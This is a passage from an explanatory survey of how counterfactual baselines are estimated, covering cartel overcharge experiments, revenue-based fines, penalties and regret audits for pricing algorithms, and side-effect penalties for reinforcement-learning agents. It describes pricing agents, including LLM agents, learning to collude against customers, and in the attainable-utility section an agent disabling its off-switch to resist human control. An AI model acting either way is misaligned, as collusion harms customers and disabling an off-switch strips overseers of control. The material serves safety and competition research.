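After a cartel ends, firms may also keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. This is hard to establish from market data. The price of citric acid, for example, had not fallen significantly 18 months after a cartel collapsed, but input costs may have been the reason. Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, studied the question in a laboratory, where they controlled costs.

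In the experiment, 228 students were recruited and put in markets of three. Each student played a firm with a unit cost of 90 and chose a whole-number price from 90 to 102. The firm with the lowest price made the sale, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared the profit. Without collusion, the most profitable equilibrium was for all three to charge 91.

In most versions of the experiment, the students could agree to charge 102 during the first ten rounds. They agreed by pressing a button. All three had to accept, and nothing forced them to keep the agreement. After round ten, they lost this option without warning and played at least ten more rounds. One version had no agreements, and another began with ten additional rounds before agreements became possible.

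Two versions included a fine of 5 points, and an undiscovered agreement had a 16 per cent chance of being detected each round. In one of these versions, students could also report their own cartel in return for a lower fine. The fine didn't depend on the prices they charged, so unlike real firms facing a damages claim, the students couldn't gain by keeping later prices high to make the overcharge look smaller.

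Prices stayed high anyway. In the basic version, with agreements and no fines, the market price averaged 6.0 points above cost in the first ten rounds and 5.7 in the next ten. In the version where students could never make agreements, the average in those later rounds was 2.1. With fines, it was 3.0, but few of these markets had formed successful cartels. Across the versions that kept the same groups, markets where the cartel had held for all ten rounds charged about 1.3 points more in the next five than markets where it had never held, after allowing for their other recent behaviour. This effect had disappeared by round 16. Chowdhury and Crede suggest that the students had learned to trust one another and were also reluctant to change a price that was working.

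To test the first explanation, Chowdhury and Crede ran a version in which students changed groups after round ten. The average margin dropped from 4.5 points to 2.6. They see this as evidence that banning convicted managers from an industry could bring prices down. But the students knew in advance that they would change groups, which had already made them more likely to cheat on their agreements.

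Chowdhury and Crede then estimated the overcharge for each of the 19 cartels in markets that stayed together. With post-cartel prices as the baseline, the estimates were too low by an average of 45 per cent. Using prices from both before and after the cartel reduced the average shortfall to 24 per cent. The average true overcharge over a cartel's lifetime was 53.8 points, but the average estimate from post-cartel prices was 17.4, about two thirds less. This gap is larger than 45 per cent because the estimates fell short by a larger share where overcharges were highest. A customer relying on post-cartel prices would therefore recover the smallest share of the harm from the most successful cartels.

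The size of the error is uncertain, ranging from 20 per cent in the version with self-reporting (four cartels) to 78 per cent in the basic version (six cartels). The researchers also had to choose a "true" competitive price. They used the average price from the ten additional rounds, which only one version had, and this was 3.5 points above cost. They considered this a fairer comparison than the version without agreements, because students who expected to make agreements later might price differently from the start. The estimated shortfall would have been larger if they had used the lower prices from the version without agreements.

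### Why authorities fine on revenue

A competition authority can avoid most of these problems by basing its fine on the cartel's sales, which appear in the firms' accounts. *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) explains that the European Commission typically takes 15 to 20 per cent of a firm's annual sales of the product, multiplies that by the number of years in the cartel and adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 per cent of one year's sales. A firm with annual sales of €100 million in a five-year cartel would face a fine of €90 million at the lower rates, before any adjustments and a cap linked to its total turnover. The calculation is the same whether the cartel raised prices by 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

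American fines start at 20 per cent of affected sales, a rate based on the assumption that cartels gain 10 per cent on average. Applying the same assumption to every cartel avoids having to estimate a but-for price in each case. Estimates of the true average vary widely. One analysis that Haucap and colleagues cite corrected published overcharge estimates for bias and found a mean of 15.5 per cent.

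Basing fines on sales weakens the link between the penalty and the harm. Haucap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Bolotova and Connor found that fines rose with a cartel's sales but fell as its overcharge rose. Bolotova and Connor attributed this to guilty pleas and leniency programmes, which reduce the fines of some of the most harmful cartels. The overcharges in their data were estimated with methods like those above, so the exact relationship is uncertain. Random errors in those estimates could hide a positive relationship, but they wouldn't normally turn it into a negative one.

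A revenue fine also gives the cartel a reason to charge more. Suppose the authority catches a cartel with probability α and fines it a share r of its revenue. If c is the unit cost and q the quantity sold, the expected profit is

(p − c)q − αr·pq = (1 − αr) · (p − c/(1 − αr)) · q

The cartel therefore chooses the same price as an unpunished monopoly with a higher cost, c/(1 − αr) instead of c. With a cost of 47, a one-in-five chance of detection and a fine equal to revenue, it prices as though its cost were 58.75. If customers buy 100 − p units, the fine raises its best price from 73.5 to about 79.4.

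A fine on profit leaves the cartel's most profitable price at 73.5, because it takes the same share of profit at every price. Ordinary damages have the same effect if the competitive price equals cost, because the overcharge on the units sold then equals the cartel's profit. To push the price down, the authority has to multiply the overcharge per unit by a quantity the cartel can't change, such as the amount customers would have bought under competition. Otherwise the cartel can offset a higher overcharge per unit by selling fewer units.

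If damages are calculated on a fixed quantity, a fixed error in the estimated but-for price doesn't change the cartel's price, provided that price stays above the estimate. Ordinary damages depend on actual sales, so the same error does change the cartel's price. Suppose the cartel expects to pay back half of any estimated overcharge, and the court puts the but-for price at 57 instead of 47. The cartel's most profitable price falls from 73.5 to 68.5, because each extra unit it sells now costs it less in damages. Its expected profit after damages rises from about 351 to 496, so the error makes forming a cartel more attractive, even though customers pay less once it exists.

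### Testing three kinds of fine

Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025), in *How the design of cartel fines affects prices*, tested revenue, profit and overcharge fines on 279 students, mostly undergraduates, in Amsterdam. They used the market from the last example, in which three firms each had a unit cost of 47 and the firm with the lowest price won the whole market. A cartel formed if all three firms voted for it, and they could then discuss prices freely in an online chat. Each round, the cartel had a 20 per cent chance of detection.

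Each participant faced only one kind of fine. The researchers set the rates so that a firm would pay roughly 546 points under any of them if its cartel charged the price theory predicted. Any differences in behaviour should therefore come from the basis of the fine, not its size.

| Basis of fine | Predicted cartel price | Average price cartels agreed | Average market price with a cartel | Share of market rounds with a cartel |
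|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 79.4 | 75.1 | 71.5 | 71% |
| Profit | 73.5 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 78% |
| Overcharge | 63.7 | 68.5 | 64.6 | 72% |

Agreed prices followed the predicted order, and the difference between each pair was statistically significant. Under revenue fines, 59 per cent of agreements were above 73.5, the price that would earn the most without fines. Market prices were lower than agreed prices on average because some cartels never settled on a price and some members undercut the others. Across all markets, including those without a cartel, prices averaged 65.6 under revenue fines, 63.7 under profit fines and 60.1 under overcharge fines.

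The basis of the fine had no significant effect on how often cartels formed, how many existed or how often they formed again after detection. In theory, overcharge fines might make cartels less stable, because a member who undercuts the others can triple its sales, which also triples a fine on revenue or profit but doesn't increase an overcharge fine. But each group in this experiment had a 90 per cent chance of playing another round together, which was in theory enough to sustain a cartel under any of the three fines. The tests could also have missed a moderate difference, because they treated each set of nine participants as one observation and so had only 10 or 11 observations per type of fine.

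The experiment gave the authority the true competitive price of 47, which a real authority would have to estimate. A fixed error in the estimate wouldn't change the cartel's best price under the overcharge fine unless the estimate came out above 63.7.

An estimate that rises with the cartel's own price does more damage. Suppose the authority used prices from after the cartel and missed 45 per cent of any overcharge, the average shortfall in Chowdhury and Crede's experiment. A cartel that expected this would charge about 68.1, so the fine would achieve only 55 per cent of its intended price reduction.

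Engilbertsson and colleagues think authorities could estimate overcharges, since courts already do so in damages cases, but they warn that this could delay fines considerably. They regard a fine on profit as a particularly attractive alternative because it removes the incentive to raise prices further and doesn't require estimating the but-for price. The authority would still have to measure costs, and would lose the lower prices that overcharge fines produced in the experiment.

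Some evidence also favours the present system. Haucap and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to a database of international cartels and found that overcharges in the EU seem to have fallen after the Commission introduced its current revenue-based guidelines in 2006. This is consistent with the experiment, which kept the size of fines constant, because heavier fines may restrain cartels even when basing them on revenue encourages higher prices.

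## Penalising pricing algorithms for charging above a competitive benchmark

Researchers who simulate pricing algorithms set the market's demand and costs themselves, so they can calculate the but-for price, which is what competing sellers would charge, without econometrics. In these simulations, algorithms often learn to charge above this price without being told to collude, and several researchers have tried to prevent this with penalties.

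Most of the studies use a market that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, both sellers set their prices at the same time, and customers choose between the two products or buy neither.

### Scoring collusion from 0 to 1

Researchers usually report the result as a score:

score = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

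The competitive profit is what a seller earns in the one-shot equilibrium, where the sellers meet only once. The monopoly profit is what each product would earn if one owner set both prices. In the standard market, competing sellers charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 per potential customer, while a monopolist charges 1.925 and earns 0.337 on each product. A seller that earns 0.28, halfway between the two profits, therefore scores 0.5.

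Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out the calculation. At the one-shot equilibrium, each seller's price satisfies

price = cost + 0.25 / (1 − market share)

The market share depends on the prices, so a computer has to solve the equation numerically. The 0.25 describes how strongly customers distinguish between the products. A real supervisor would know neither this number nor the sellers' costs. If the supervisor believed that a unit cost 1.2 instead of 1, it would calculate a competitive price of 1.650. Sellers could then raise prices 39 per cent of the way from the true competitive price to the monopoly price and still look competitive.

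Some researchers, including Garra, put prices instead of profits into the formula, which changes the scores. If both sellers charge 1.60, they score 0.28 on price and 0.43 on profit. A score above zero does not prove that sellers coordinated, because sellers that chose prices at random scored 0.38 on profit in a version of the market studied in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026).

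In some markets, the benchmark prices can't be calculated from a formula. Standard formulas don't work for an airline selling a fixed number of seats before departure, because sales come in whole seats and stop when the plane is full. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated two such airlines over 20 selling periods. To find the monopoly price, they used an optimiser to find the prices that maximised the airlines' total profit. To find the competitive price, they assumed that each airline fixed its whole price schedule before sales opened, then searched numerically for a pair of schedules where neither airline could earn more by changing only its own, given the seats it had. They proved that these schedules are also an equilibrium when the airlines can change prices as sales proceed.

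When the airlines had enough seats to sell 440 per period, the competitive price was 1.693, compared with 1.473 without a seat limit, because an airline that is short of seats gains less by undercutting. A supervisor who ignored the limit would score these competing airlines as almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. At about 365 seats per period, the competitive and monopoly prices are equal, so the score's denominator is zero and a supervisor can't tell from prices whether the airlines are colluding. Friedrich and colleagues trained two common kinds of learning agent in the 440-seat market, and they reached average scores of 0.43 and 0.23.

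### Penalising the price level

Garra tested a penalty on two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 that set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each round, each copy read the market's recent history and its own notes, then chose a price. The models received no further training, so the penalty could affect them only through the profit figures they read.

The simulated regulator calculates each seller's overcharge by multiplying the amount by which its price exceeds 1.473 by the number of units it sold. It adds 15 per cent of the overcharge to a running total, which shrinks by 10 per cent each round. It then multiplies the total by a probability of detection, which depends mainly on how high prices have been over the last 25 rounds, and subtracts the result from the seller's reported profit. The models weren't told about the penalty or how it was calculated.

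Garra used two prompts. The first instructed the models to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the second stated that lower prices usually increase sales volume. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds, with scores based on price.

| Condition | Price, first prompt | Score | Price, second prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
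| Written warning about a regulator | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 | −0.09 |

The penalty removed most of the excess with the first prompt. Prices with the second prompt were already below the competitive level, so there was little to penalise. Each figure comes from only seven runs, and Garra calls the results exploratory.

The models cut their prices even though they could have earned more, after the penalty, by both keeping prices high. If both sellers held their price at 1.73, each would earn about 31.2 per round and lose 5.2 to the penalty, leaving 26.0, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price.

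The regulator also had the exact competitive price. If it had used 1.65 instead, it would have measured an overcharge of 0.08 per unit for a seller charging 1.73, rather than 0.26. A real regulator would have to estimate the benchmark from market data, which might include prices the algorithms had set themselves.

Garra also tried adding a third seller that charged random prices clustered around the benchmark of 1.473, so this remedy used the benchmark too. The models' prices fell to 1.325 with the first prompt and 1.290 with the second. But the extra competition also lowered the competitive price to 1.389, so any new seller would have caused part of the fall.

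In a University of Mannheim dissertation, *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, Schlechtinger (2024) showed that statistical models could predict from pricing data whether learning agents were heading towards collusion. A supervising algorithm then used such predictions during training. One version changed the prices the agents had chosen, and another adjusted their rewards, penalising collusion and rewarding competition. Schlechtinger reports that the supervised agents competed instead of cooperating.

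A supervisor like this can run without a formula for the competitive price, but it is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so someone still has to decide which examples count as collusive. If those labels rest on a wrong benchmark, the supervisor will learn the same mistake.

### Penalising retaliation

Another approach is to penalise algorithms for retaliating against price cuts, because the threat of retaliation may keep prices high. A seller that undercuts its rival gains customers immediately, but it may lose more later if the rival starts a price war. If the rival wouldn't retaliate, undercutting would be profitable and high prices should fall.

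Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, built a training method called CURB on this idea. They applied it mainly to Q-learning agents. Each agent keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given the pair of prices from the previous round, and usually picks the price with the highest estimate.

CURB compares how an agent prices after its rival has cut its price with how it prices otherwise. The deviation measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose an agent charges a high price 90 per cent of the time when its rival hasn't cut, but only 30 per cent of the time after a cut, and charges a low price the rest of the time. The distance is

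½ × (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6

On a scale where monopoly profit is 1, competitive profit is 0.66, so the gain from full collusion is 0.34. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the agent loses 0.12 each round, about a third of that gain.

The baseline here is the agent's own behaviour when its rival hasn't cut its price, so the penalty requires a definition of a price cut but not a competitive price. Sivachandran and Paleja define a cut as any price below the rival's median price over the last 500 rounds.

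Removing retaliation isn't enough, because two agents that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, incur no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore added belief injection. Every 100 rounds, the program gives each agent five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival, the rival doesn't react and the agent earns more. The program calculates those earnings from the market's true demand and costs, so CURB as a whole still uses information that a real supervisor lacks.

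The penalty and belief injection were both necessary to bring the profit score close to zero. Without intervention, agents charged about 1.82 and scored 0.88 on profit. At a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone lowered the score only partly, and belief injection alone hardly lowered it. Together they brought the average price to about 1.47 and the score to 0.003. A weight of 0.05 had almost no effect even with belief injection, and a market with three sellers needed a weight of 0.5.

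Sivachandran and Paleja also offer a proof that a heavy enough penalty rules out any stable outcome that depends on punishment, but the proof has a gap. As they note, once an agent's policy has settled, the penalty is the same whichever price it charges next. The penalty therefore can't change which price ranks highest in the agent's table. The proof compares the settled policy with another that would incur no penalty, but a Q-learning agent never makes that comparison. In the experiments, the penalty does change slightly with each price, because the program recalculates it from the last 500 rounds. The case for CURB therefore depends on the experiments.

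### Measuring regret

An auditor can also check whether a seller would have earned more by charging other prices while its rival's prices stayed the same. The profit given up is called regret. The computer scientist Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed such an audit in 2024, and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline 2026) reviews it.

Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge 1.80 and each earns 0.327 per potential customer. Either seller could have earned 0.364 by charging 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.80, so each has a regret of 0.037, or 11 per cent of its profit. At the competitive price, regret is zero. A seller can't excuse its regret by arguing that a price cut would have started a price war, because the audit defines competitive behaviour as responding well to the prices the rival actually charged.

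The audit uses swap regret, which finds the best replacement separately for each price the seller used. For example, it might find that the seller should have charged 1.61 whenever it charged 1.80, but was right to charge 1.50 when it did. This allows for sellers who know something about demand that the auditor doesn't, as long as they use that knowledge well. A simpler measure finds a single price to replace all the seller's prices. Hartline explains that an algorithm can do well on that measure while a rival manipulates the algorithm into outcomes that are worse for customers.

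To calculate regret, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. In the original version of the audit, the algorithm must therefore try every price with some minimum probability. With enough data, the test will very probably pass a seller whose regret is within a tolerance the auditor chooses, and fail one whose regret is more than twice that tolerance. Halving either the tolerance or the minimum probability quadruples the number of rounds needed for this guarantee.

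The auditor doesn't need the algorithm's source code, but it needs the seller's costs. If it doesn't know them, it assumes the cost that minimises the seller's regret, which lets some high prices through. Two sellers that always charge 1.80 and have a true cost of 1 look like competing sellers with a cost of about 1.38. Hartline reports that simulated Q-learning agents passed the audit in this way. Even a rough upper limit on costs would help, because an auditor that could show costs were well below 1.38 would catch these two sellers.

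The audit is a test rather than a training penalty. It would lower prices only if sellers had a reason to pass it, such as a fine for failing.

### Does retaliation hold prices up?

Penalising retaliation can work only if retaliation is what keeps prices high. The standard test, which Calvano and colleagues used, forces one trained agent to cut its price for a round. The rival typically cuts its price too, and then both return to their earlier prices. Researchers have read this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

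But a rival's price cut lowers the price that maximises a seller's profit in the current round. In the standard market, that price is 1.61 when the rival charges 1.80 and 1.53 when the rival charges 1.60. Arslan and colleagues calculated how a seller maximising only current-round profit would have reacted in their experiment and subtracted that from the agents' actual reactions. When the rival could detect the cut, the profit-maximising reaction accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment.

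They also found that one such calculation isn't enough, because innocent sellers can behave in different ways. One might move gradually towards its best response to the rival's latest price. Another might respond to the rival's average price over several rounds. If the researcher's reference seller uses only the latest price, the first seller correctly shows no punishment, but the second gets a negative score, which could hide real retaliation. If the reference seller uses the average, the second gets the correct score, but the first appears to punish.

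Arslan and colleagues therefore count a response as punishment only if it exceeds both references. They tried 192 combinations of innocent behaviour and price cuts of different lengths, and none exceeded both. A simulated seller that punished forever exceeded both by a wide margin.

Their main experiment shows that a test for retaliation can miss high prices. They randomly assigned agents either to keep the same rival or to change rivals regularly. Keeping the same rival raised the profit score by an average of 0.27 over training (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). It also raised the score in the half of the conditions where agents couldn't see their rival's prices and so couldn't retaliate. In those conditions, the difference was 0.52 by the end of training.

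CURB's penalty would rarely apply in those markets, because the agents can't respond to a price cut they don't see. A check for regret would work better, because among the pairs that stayed together without seeing each other's prices, a moderate price cut would have raised an agent's profit immediately in 80 per cent of cases.

Arslan and colleagues suspect that agents which meet repeatedly learn from the same rounds, so their profit estimates drift upward together. Only about half of the predictions they made from this explanation were correct in direction.

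In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined the standard test using 1,024 trained pairs of Q-learning agents. They reproduced the familiar result that the rival lowers its price after a forced price cut (1,013 pairs) and prices then return to their earlier pattern (1,006 pairs). But when they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also lowered its price in 960 pairs.

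The return to high prices isn't evidence of punishment either. Once training stops, each pair of prices leads to a fixed next pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all of them and found that for 914 of the trained pairs of agents, every starting pair of prices led to the same final pattern, so these agents would return to it after any disturbance. Even agents with random tables returned to their starting prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took longer.

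A price cut lasting one round was unprofitable in 92 per cent of the trained pairs, as it should be if agents punish price cuts. But the best possible plan against each agent's partner, which could include cuts over many rounds, raised profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. In a small check with five pairs trained for as long as in the original study, the gain was 10.4 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try these more profitable plans.

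This may help explain why CURB's penalty alone achieved only part of the reduction. If threats aren't keeping prices high, removing the threats won't necessarily lower them. But belief injection alone should have worked better than it did if agents only needed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

Other algorithms may learn more effective punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied soft actor-critic agents, which use neural networks instead of a table and can choose any price in a range. Within about 50,000 rounds, 36 per cent of simulations reached high prices with punishments that made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the others, a profitable deviation typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. These results are compatible with the 17.5 per cent that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, because their figure came from plans that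 could last many rounds. Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB on Q-learning agents with tables and with neural networks, but not on soft actor-critic agents.

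## Estimating what would have happened had the agent done nothing

For an agent that might damage its surroundings, the counterfactual baseline is a state of the world. Researchers have mostly used three baselines, each compared with sₜ, the actual state after t steps. The simplest is the starting-state baseline, s₀, which is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline, sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would be in after t steps if the agent had been idle from step 0. The stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state it would be in if the agent had been idle only after step t − 1.

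Designers can simply record the starting state, but they have to predict the other two.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the baselines using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. Suppose the belt has three squares, and the vase starts on square 1 and moves one square per step. The agent pushes the vase off immediately and then stands still.

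| Step | Actual position of vase | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off the belt | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 2 |
| 2 | Off the belt | Square 1 | Square 3 | Off the belt |
| 3 | Off the belt | Square 1 | Broken | Off the belt |

From step 2 on, the stepwise baseline matches the actual state, because an idle agent would leave the vase where it is. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is broken from step 3, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation.

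### Interference

The starting-state baseline can penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it, while the agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere in the room. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that this baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

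The starting state can also be too low a standard, because people may be improving the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a "baseline value" as how well things would go for the designer if nobody deployed the agent. The paper uses this value as a threshold for harm rather than as part of a training penalty. Its model has separate probabilities for how the world changes without the agent, and the designer is uncertain about them.

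In the worked example, people gradually move the world towards a state they prefer, and the baseline value is about 7.8. If the world stayed as it was at the start, the value would be about 4.1. An agent that froze everything in place would therefore match the starting-state baseline perfectly, but people would lose nearly half the value they would otherwise have had.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline gives the agent no incentive to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But it can lead an agent to rescue a vase and then break it, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

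Suppose the agent on the vase belt earns 50 for the rescue in a 20-step episode, and loses 2 at each step when the vase is intact but would have been broken in the baseline. If it leaves the vase off the belt, it loses 36 over steps 3 to 20 and ends with 14. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 6, it loses only 6 and ends with 44. A smaller penalty would narrow this difference but not remove it. With a penalty of 10 per step, the agent would end with a positive total only if it offset the rescue.

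The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the agent once for moving the vase, at the step when it does so, and adds no penalty if the agent then does nothing.

### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline has the opposite weakness. If an action sets a slow accident in motion, the damage is already part of the baseline by the time it occurs, so the agent isn't penalized for it. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates the future with the agent idle. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them.

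Krakovna and colleagues combine all the steps of a rollout into one value:

rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here V₀ is the value of the state where the rollout starts, V₁ is the value one idle step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Let the value be 1 while a vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. If the agent puts a safe vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later, the rollout value is 1 − γ². Without that action it would be 1, so the agent immediately receives a penalty of γ², which is 0.81 when γ is 0.9. If the vase would take 20 steps to break, the penalty would be only 0.12, so a low γ makes the penalty for slow damage small.

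Rollouts need a model that stays accurate over many steps, and they take a lot of computation. Comparing five possible actions in a single state over a nine-step window requires simulating about 45 steps. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts only at the end of such a window, which is simpler but misses damage that happens after the window ends. Rollouts also start from a state that the agent helped to produce, so the agent might learn to arrange that state in its favour.

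Even an accurate rollout can give the wrong incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this damage when it opens the door, because if it then did nothing, the door would stay open and the vase would break. After that, leaving the door open adds no penalty, because the vase breaks in both rollouts, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

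In the inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact, so an agent penalised against this baseline does have a reason to close the door. Closing the door is a useful kind of offsetting. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, although Krakovna and colleagues had earlier favoured the stepwise one.

To prevent harmful offsetting, it suggests rewarding states rather than actions. Suppose the agent on the vase belt earned 3 for every step the vase was safe, instead of 50 for removing it. Breaking the vase would then save 2 per step in penalties but lose 3 in reward.

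Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps ahead and compares the whole plan with being idle for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door, but no reason to reverse changes it made long ago. Naiff and Goel consider old changes more dangerous to undo, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. This approach still misses damage that occurs after the planning period.

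### When doing nothing is harmful

Doing nothing can cause a crash, as in the earlier example of a car on a motorway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) warns that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline may treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action.

Suppose a car is going round a bend. Staying on the road has a value of 100, staying on the road but spilling coffee over the seats has a value of 95, and crashing has a value of 0. If "doing nothing" means letting go of the wheel, the car crashes and the baseline is 0. A penalty on changes in either direction is then 100 for driving normally, 95 for spilling the coffee and 0 for crashing. A penalty on losses alone is 0 in all three cases, so it discourages neither the spill nor the crash.

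Krakovna and colleagues, who first used the coffee example, suggest a baseline in which the car keeps following the road, but such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the particular task. Naiff and Goel note that the same problem affects any job that is dangerous to interrupt. If the car would never have set off without the agent, the inaction baseline includes no crash, but the agent is then penalized for every lasting effect of the journey.

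The 2020 paper argues that a baseline should represent what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe, because the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes it didn't cause. This is reasonable for a storm or a stranger's accident, but less convincing when the agent is driving a car, because its own driving made it dangerous to do nothing.

A penalty for damage can also stop an agent from helping. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a person trapped in a vat that the agent could smash. When the vat stood on the agent's shortest route, an agent with no penalty smashed it and freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, even though it had no incentive to help. Adding a side-effect penalty reduced this to 0.3 per cent. Adding a reward for improving the person's prospects, alongside the penalty,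 raised it to 99.8 per cent.

### Measuring lost options

Once designers have a baseline state, they need a way to measure how far the actual state is from it. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures the options the agent has lost. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the agent can't reach y, the reachability is 0. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the actual state s with the baseline state s′:

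d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room can be in four states, depending on which of two vases are broken. If both vases are intact in the baseline, the agent could reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

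Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, comes from Turner and colleagues. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which they call auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward is

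reward − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If doing nothing would leave two auxiliary goals worth 10 and 6, and an action would leave them worth 8 and 7, the penalty is λ · (2 + 1)/16. The auxiliary goals can be random, because breaking a vase or a machine affects many goals. Five random goals were enough in most of the tests.

AUP counts gains as well as losses because an agent may gain from resisting human control. For example, an agent that disables its off-switch keeps options it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

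The off-switch example also shows why AUP needs rollouts. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value for goal i if the agent is idle for one step and then pursues that goal as well as it can, which might mean disabling the switch a moment later. Doing nothing therefore has almost the same value as disabling the switch immediately. In Turner and colleagues' example, the penalty is only 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor they used in their experiments.

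### Gridworld tests of the three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines with several measures, including relative reachability and attainable utility. They trained Q-learning agents on small grids and used a perfect simulator to find out what would happen if the agent did nothing. Scores ran from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour.

On the sushi belt, agents with the starting-state baseline and either of these two measures took the dish and scored 0. Agents with the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to 1. Unreachability caused no interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so its penalty was always at the maximum.

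On the vase belt, most versions with the inaction baseline put the vase back and scored 0. Relative reachability avoided this when γ was 1 and the penalty counted only lost options. The agent could always return the vase to the belt, so rescuing it removed no options and incurred no penalty. Every version with the stepwise baseline did well. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on the vase belt and 0.8 on the sushi belt, so the penalty made behaviour worse in the versions that failed.

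Turner and colleagues used five grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Except where the table indicates otherwise, the agents with a penalty planned ahead using a perfect simulator.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase (offsetting) | Pallet (interference) |
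|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, no simulator or rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
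| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

Both papers found the same failures, but each grid was built to expose one fault, so the results show that these faults can occur, but not how often they would occur elsewhere. The stepwise baseline did best partly because neither paper included a case like the open door. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty weight for each grid using a score of the agent's true performance, including its safety. The designer of a real machine wouldn't have that score.

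### Estimating side effects in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley created SafeLife, a much larger test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. Disturbing green patterns does not affect its reward, and the researchers use these patterns to measure side effects.

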